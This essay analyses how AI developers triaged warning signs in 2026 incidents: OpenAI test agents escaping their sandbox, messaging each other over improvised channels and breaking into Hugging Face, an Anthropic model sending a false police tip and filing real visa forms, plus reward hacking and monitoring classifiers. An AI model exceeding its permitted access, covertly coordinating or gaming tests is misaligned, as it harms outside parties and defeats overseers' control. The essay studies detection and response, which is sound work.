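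Under the precautionary rule, staff would have paused the test on 27 June until someone could explain the messages. That was two weeks before the agents first gained access to Hugging Face's production systems. But a pause would have helped only if staff had used it to investigate the agents' behaviour. After the July outage, for example, OpenAI rebuilt the server and resumed hacking tests on 7 July, but agents reached the internet again early the next day through a different weakness.

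Responders in July treated the outage mainly as a security breach to repair. The staff who handled the June alert had already identified the messages between agents, but the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know about them or understand their significance. The July responders needed a record connecting the outage to the earlier signals, which a higher triage priority would not have given them.

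Connecting the signals could also have raised the estimated danger. Suppose staff saw a 1% chance that the agents would attack an outside system, and that each of the three signals (in May, June and July) was five times as likely to appear if the agents were going to attack as if they were not. Any one signal would raise the probability to about 5%, and all three together would raise it to 56%. The actual increase would be smaller because the signals partly overlapped, with at least two involving the same messaging.

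How disruptive the precautionary rule would have been depends on what triggers it. OpenAI says that reward hacking, in which a model finds an unintended way to score well, occurs in all current frontier language models. Most of the cheating it found in training involved looking up answers on public websites or in a project's version history. If a team paused every test in which an agent cheated, it might never complete a test. Unauthorised messages between agents would be a more practical trigger, because OpenAI found that agents rarely used improvised channels during training.

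After the incident, OpenAI adopted a rule of this more selective kind. Its most severe alerts now page staff at any hour, and staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive. In June, staff let the test continue although they hadn't explained the behaviour. The new rule would have required a pause if OpenAI had classed the alert as severe, because the responders had confirmed that the activity was real.

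Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that detects when a model aggressively probes a test environment, tries to escape it or unexpectedly gets internet access. The classifier blocks the action, ends the task and then alerts a human. This is a practical default when a false alarm ruins only one task. If a break-in would do 1,000 times as much harm as a needless interruption, interrupting is worthwhile when more than about one alert in 1,000 would otherwise lead to a break-in.

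From 8 to 13 July, OpenAI's agents were attacking another company, but its staff had not seen the signals and had no report to rank, so neither rule would have helped. Better detection would have been more useful that week than any change to the triage queue. OpenAI believes its current system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in.

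### Whose agents were they?

Hugging Face had to respond before anyone knew whose agents had attacked it. Its *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) described an attack by autonomous AI agents, but the company didn't know which model they used. By then it had closed the weaknesses the attackers used, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials and reported the incident to law enforcement. Lowering the incident's priority because the attacker was unknown would have been a mistake, since none of those measures depended on knowing who ran the agents.

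Hugging Face found the attack by using a language model to sort security alerts from what it called "the daily noise". Staff recognised the intrusion from a combination of signals; no single alert revealed it. The attackers moved through the company's systems over a weekend, and Hugging Face later improved its alerts so that a serious one would reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

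Hugging Face also used AI agents to investigate, analysing more than 17,000 recorded events in hours rather than the usual days. Commercial models had refused the work because the logs contained real attack commands, so the company used an open model on its own computers. Preparing such tools before an incident reduces the work of investigating, which makes it worthwhile to investigate incidents that are less likely to be real.

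OpenAI took longer to work out its own role. It contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether the attack had affected its data. Even after the alert on 19 July, staff saw no sign of a connection. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, uses a conference talk by OpenAI to explain how it found out. On 20 July, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials its investigators had found. Hugging Face had already revoked them because the attackers had used them.

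OpenAI had reasons to check sooner whether its agents were responsible. Hugging Face's announcement described agents that appeared to use a tool for security research. OpenAI had been running hacking tests with such agents, and less than two weeks before the announcement it had found that someone had taken control of a server those agents used. Many other organisations run similar tools, so the chance that OpenAI was responsible may have looked small. But suppose staff had put it at 2%, and a search of the company's logs would have used resources worth 5 units and averted harm worth 1,000 units if its agents were responsible. The expected benefit would have been 20 units, four times the resources used. By 17 July, a search could no longer have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, but it might have led OpenAI to stop its tests before the agents gained further access to OpenAI's systems on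 19 July.

Independent evidence about the early signals is limited. OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to review the incident. They spent six days on site and examined the behaviour of roughly 700 agents, according to InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026). But Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to cover only 7 to 13 July. The account of how staff ranked the signals in May and June therefore comes from the company itself.

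### A false tip to the police

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website, filling in a form to say that it might have information about an unsolved murder listed there. Anthropic had set the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

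| Date | What the police knew | What Anthropic knew |
|---|---|---|
| 18 July | The site received a tip, which ended up marked as spam | Nothing |
| Late September | Nothing more | It detected the submission |
| 7 October | Anthropic told them about the tip, and they found it in the site's records | It knew the model, the form and the date |
| 9 October | They had confirmed that the site never forwarded the tip to them | It published a report on this and other unintended actions |

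The police had to triage the tip, which was itself a poorly evidenced report. The tip was false, so ranking it low was the right result. Under a precautionary rule, it might have gone to detectives, who would have spent time on an invented lead and perhaps raised a grieving family's hopes. This is the only one of the three incidents in which discounting weak evidence clearly worked.

One correct result doesn't show that the spam filter is a good triage rule, though, because it may also discard genuine tips. If one in 500 messages marked as spam contained a real lead, and each took ten minutes to read and check, finding that lead would take about 83 hours. A police department might consider this worthwhile in a murder case, especially if it could dismiss most of the messages after reading them for a few seconds.

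Anthropic's failure was different because nobody at the company had seen the submission until late September. There was no report to rank before then, so neither a discount for uncertainty nor a precautionary rule would have made a difference. Only a monitor or an earlier review of the model's activity could have helped.

The same was probably true, at least at first, of a related case. Hoefer describes an Anthropic model that was supposed to complete a practice copy of a US visa form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. It filed 20 incomplete applications in May and August, and the department processed none of them. One incomplete application looks like the work of a person who gave up halfway, so the recipient has little reason to suspect an AI model. The developer can notice the problem much more easily, because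 it can see that a model in a test has submitted a real government form. Had Anthropic noticed the first applications in May, it might have checked its other tests for similar behaviour before July.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) places the false tip in a group of cases with "minimal real-world impact" and rates the group significantly less severe than the company's earlier cybersecurity incidents. A confidence discount wouldn't have changed this ranking, because once Anthropic had detected the tip, there was little doubt about the evidence or which model was responsible.

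However, Anthropic had no obvious way to know whether the tip was in a spam folder, as it turned out to be, or whether detectives were still following it up. This uncertainty was a reason to call the police immediately, even though the incident seemed minor. Anthropic waited between one and two weeks after detecting the tip. Under the precautionary rule, it would have called on the first day, which would have required only some staff time and perhaps a second call to correct an early mistake.

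The police criticised the delay in both detecting and reporting the tip, two problems that call for different remedies. More than two months of the 81 days between the submission and the call passed before detection, so calling immediately after detection would have removed only a small part of the delay.

### Warnings that came to nothing

All three incidents are known because something had gone wrong, which makes the early signs look more obvious than they were. False alarms rarely appear in the news or in incident reports. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had missed and failed to act on several warnings. OpenAI concedes that, "with the benefit of hindsight", some of the signals could have led to an earlier response.

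Suppose agents send unauthorised messages in 100 of 10,000 test runs, and two of those 100 runs lead to a break-in. As a warning sign, the messages are then wrong 98% of the time. Someone who studies only the break-ins will miss this, because they will find a message before every one, and may conclude that such messages are an excellent predictor. A triage team deciding whether to pause needs to know how often a message leads to a break-in. If the chance is 2%, pausing is worthwhile only if a break-in is more than 49 times as bad as a needless pause.

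OpenAI's report doesn't give the number of similar alerts that staff had correctly dismissed. The closest published figures come from Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). After finding the four cases of unauthorised access mentioned earlier, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for more. An initial scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million of them, or 1.9%, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

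That is one serious incident for every 2.3 million flagged transcripts. Reviewing the transcripts at five minutes each would have taken one person more than 400 years, so a rule that treated every flag as urgent would have been useless without fast automated review.

However, these figures don't show how often suspicious behaviour is harmless. The first scan looked for features such as web addresses, which are common in ordinary work, so most of the flags were much weaker evidence than OpenAI's June alert. The flagged transcripts may also have included less serious incidents, since Anthropic ruled out only other incidents at least as severe as the four.

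A closer comparison comes from Anthropic, which separately reviewed transcripts of recent tests and found that models had exploited various mistakes in how staff had configured the test environments. None of these cases compromised outside systems. Behaviour somewhat like the early signs at OpenAI can therefore end harmlessly, but nobody can calculate how often it does without knowing the number of such cases.

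Selection can also make early signs look more common than they are, because incidents that nobody notices don't become case studies. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three of its four incidents. The search missed the fourth, from January 2026, because Anthropic had overlooked a set of transcripts from tests with internet access. Staff came across these transcripts in August while preparing material for METR. If similar incidents remain undiscovered elsewhere, the known cases exaggerate how much improving triage could help and understate the need for better detection.

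Some of these decisions are easier to excuse than others because the warning signs were less clear at the time. The GPT-4o testers had only a feeling that something was slightly off, and nobody could have inferred from that how the model would treat millions of users. In May 2026, an OpenAI team saw that agents had reached the internet when they were not allowed to. The team could tell from this that a safeguard had already failed, without having to predict an attack on Hugging Face. That was enough to justify an investigation, even if most such failures cause no harm.

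The decision of 27 June is harder to judge, but OpenAI could test it. It could mix the records of that alert with those of 99 others from the same months, remove everything staff learned later, and ask responders who don't know the outcome which tests they would pause. If they chose the June alert and only five others, the danger was recognisable and the precautionary rule would have paused few tests. If they chose it along with 60 others, the rule would have stopped a large share of OpenAI's tests, and the staff who let this one continue made a more understandable mistake.
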